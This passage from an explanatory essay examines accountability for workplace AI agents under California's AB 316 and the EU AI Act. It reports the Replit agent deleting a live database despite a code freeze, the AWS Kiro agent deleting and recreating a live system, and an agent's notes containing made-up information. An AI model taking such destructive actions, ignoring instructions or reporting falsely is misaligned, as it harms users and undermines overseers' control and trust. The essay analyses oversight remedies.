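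Still, his reasoning applies easily to an AI employee. Morgan has a name and a place on the organisation chart, but is no more separate from the manufacturer than the chatbot was from the airline.

### The defence that California ruled out

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, writes a similar principle into law. In civil lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI can't argue that it caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, and its only example of one who had tried was Air Canada.

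The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban narrow, and plaintiffs must still prove their case. During debate on the bill, the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that courts might read it as excluding all evidence about an AI system. The final text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

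Suppose Morgan sends one supplier's bank details to another, and the first supplier sues in California. The manufacturer can't defend itself by saying that Morgan acted alone. It can still argue that the leak didn't cause the supplier's loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the software's vendor was partly at fault. A victim of unforeseeable harm may therefore still get nothing, which leaves some of Matthias's gap open.

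AB 316 also doesn't cover discipline inside a company. The manufacturer might have to pay the supplier, but it would still have to decide whether Dana or the IT department had done anything wrong.

### What applies in the EU in December 2026

The EU's AI Act tells organisations how to supervise certain AI systems before anything goes wrong. It calls an organisation that uses an AI system a "deployer". According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must also tell workers before subjecting them to such a system.

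These duties do not yet apply. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the category that includes workplace systems. One reason was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one had appeared by then. Systems already in use before December 2027 will come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, except that public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

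A separate duty to disclose AI interactions has applied since 2 August 2026, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The duty helps people know they are dealing with software, but not who answers for it.

Many workplace agents will remain outside the high-risk rules even after 2027. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists as high-risk AI meant for recruiting people, deciding on their promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks according to their behaviour or traits, and monitoring and evaluating their performance. It also lists areas such as credit scoring and border control, but not bookkeeping, programming or ordinary customer service.

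| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Invoice or coding agent | Agent that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | In force | Included | Included |
| EU duty to disclose AI interactions | In force | Included if it deals directly with people | Included if it deals directly with people |
| EU oversight and logging duties | Start on 2 December 2027 | Normally outside | Included, with an exception for older systems |

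An agent's risk classification depends more on its job than on its technology or title. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance classifies a scheduler as high-risk if it ranks workers by punctuality and ratings, then gives the best shifts to those at the top. A tool that only arranges interview times is exempt. An assistant that answers new employees' questions is outside the rules unless it also monitors staff or contributes to their evaluations. Morgan could become high-risk if Dana asked it to score the junior clerk's accuracy.

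Mona, the agent that interviewed applicants and chose the baristas for a Stockholm café, was doing high-risk work by this definition. It did so in April 2026, long before the oversight duties begin. The work might still have counted as high-risk if a person had approved Mona's choices. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, a system that shortlists or ranks candidates is high-risk even if a human makes the final decision.

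An agent outside these rules can still cost its owner money. The Moffatt case was decided under the ordinary law of negligence, without any special law on AI.

### Two deletions and two explanations

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building software with an agent made by Replit, a coding company. The agent deleted his live database even though he had declared a code freeze, a ban on changes. According to SFist (2025), the agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked" and ignored an instruction to show every change before making it.

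Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that the agent had deleted the data and that this "should never be possible". NDTV reports that he offered a refund, promised an investigation and said Replit was separating customers' test databases from their live ones. He named the software as the immediate cause but treated prevention as the company's job.

The agent's confession is weak evidence of what went wrong, though it may look like accountability, because a language model can write that it panicked whether or not anything like panic occurred. Early information about the damage was also unreliable. Lemkin posted that Replit had told him the database could not be restored, but the restoration worked, according to LatestLY.

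Amazon gave a very different explanation for a disruption at its cloud division, AWS, in December 2025. For 13 hours, some customers couldn't use Cost Explorer, which shows their spending. The *Financial Times*, citing four unnamed people, linked this to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro made the change without oversight. In TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, one of the newspaper's sources says the engineers let the agent work without intervention and calls the outages "entirely foreseeable".

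Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and that only one service in one region was affected.

The two accounts of the AWS disruption mostly differ over which cause to emphasise. If the reports are right, the agent chose a drastic fix, an engineer let it run, and the agent had wider access than intended. The disruption probably wouldn't have happened if any one of these had been absent. Amazon reasonably attributes the access settings to human error, but an engineer with the same access might have hesitated before deleting a live system.

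"User error" also doesn't specify which user was at fault. The Decoder reports that the tools had an operator's permissions and that AWS made peer review mandatory only after the incidents. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that managers had set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely. The organisation made those decisions, so blaming the engineer alone would create a moral crumple zone, although Amazon's statement doesn't single anyone out.

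Each company's explanation served its own interests, since Replit was answering an angry customer in public and Amazon was defending a product it sells. Their fixes are more informative than their explanations, because both companies restricted what an agent could do without a further check. Both agents were coding tools rather than AI teammates with personas, so the incidents show that permissions matter but not what effect a job title has.

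### An owner who can stop the agent

A company can make these disputes easier to settle by giving each agent a named owner, its own account and a log that connects its actions to its instructions. Incidents like these show what can go wrong without such measures, but not how much harm they would prevent.

A named owner gives a customer or an auditor somebody to ask, and the EU will require something similar for high-risk systems. The collapse of Barings bank shows what can happen when nobody clearly has that role. But a name alone isn't enough, and the privacy association IAPP warns that companies often treat an organisation chart as sufficient proof of human oversight. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, likewise argues that overseeing an AI system has to be a real job.

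Lemkin's experience shows why software controls have to back up an owner's formal authority over an agent. The code freeze was only an instruction, so the agent could break it. Removing the agent's access to the live database would have stopped it, however it interpreted the instruction. Dana should be able to suspend Morgan's account at any hour without waiting for the IT department.

There is less evidence that ownership makes people more careful, and the experiment with ALEX-3 gave some reason to doubt it.

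### Its own account

The AWS disruption is the best evidence for giving agents separate accounts. AWS normally required several people to approve a major change, according to Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*. But Kiro inherited the permissions of the engineer overseeing it, which were broader than intended, so its change didn't trigger the approval step.

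If an agent has its own account, a company can give it narrower permissions than the person it works for. An engineer may need the power to delete a live system in an emergency, while the agent's account could require a second person's approval for every such deletion. Separate accounts also let an auditor tell the agent's actions from the person's.

However, a separate account with the same excessive permissions would have failed in the same way. The incident therefore supports tight permissions at least as strongly as a separate identity.

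### Logs that connect actions to instructions

Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Without it, the case would have depended on Moffatt's memory of the conversation, since the airline gave the tribunal no information about its system. Most people harmed by an agent won't have a screenshot, because they never see the exchange that led to the harm, so they depend on the company's records.

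A useful log records who requested a task, which instructions and model version the agent had at the time, which files it opened, what it did and who approved it. With such a log, the manufacturer could work out why it overpaid by €480. If Morgan's instructions were to accept any letter from the supplier, whoever wrote them is mainly at fault. If the instructions were to match the part numbers and Morgan failed to, the company has learned that it can't rely on the model for this check. If Morgan flagged a mismatch and Dana approved the payment anyway, she needs to explain why.

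The software around the agent should write the log automatically, because an agent's own notes can contain made-up information, as Kyle's did at HurumoAI. Logs also need to be kept long enough for audits. The EU's six-month minimum would be too short if an annual audit found the overpayment eight months later. Logs can also be unfair because they leave out context. A log might show that Dana approved the packet after four seconds, but not that 60 more packets were waiting and her manager had told her to clear them by noon.
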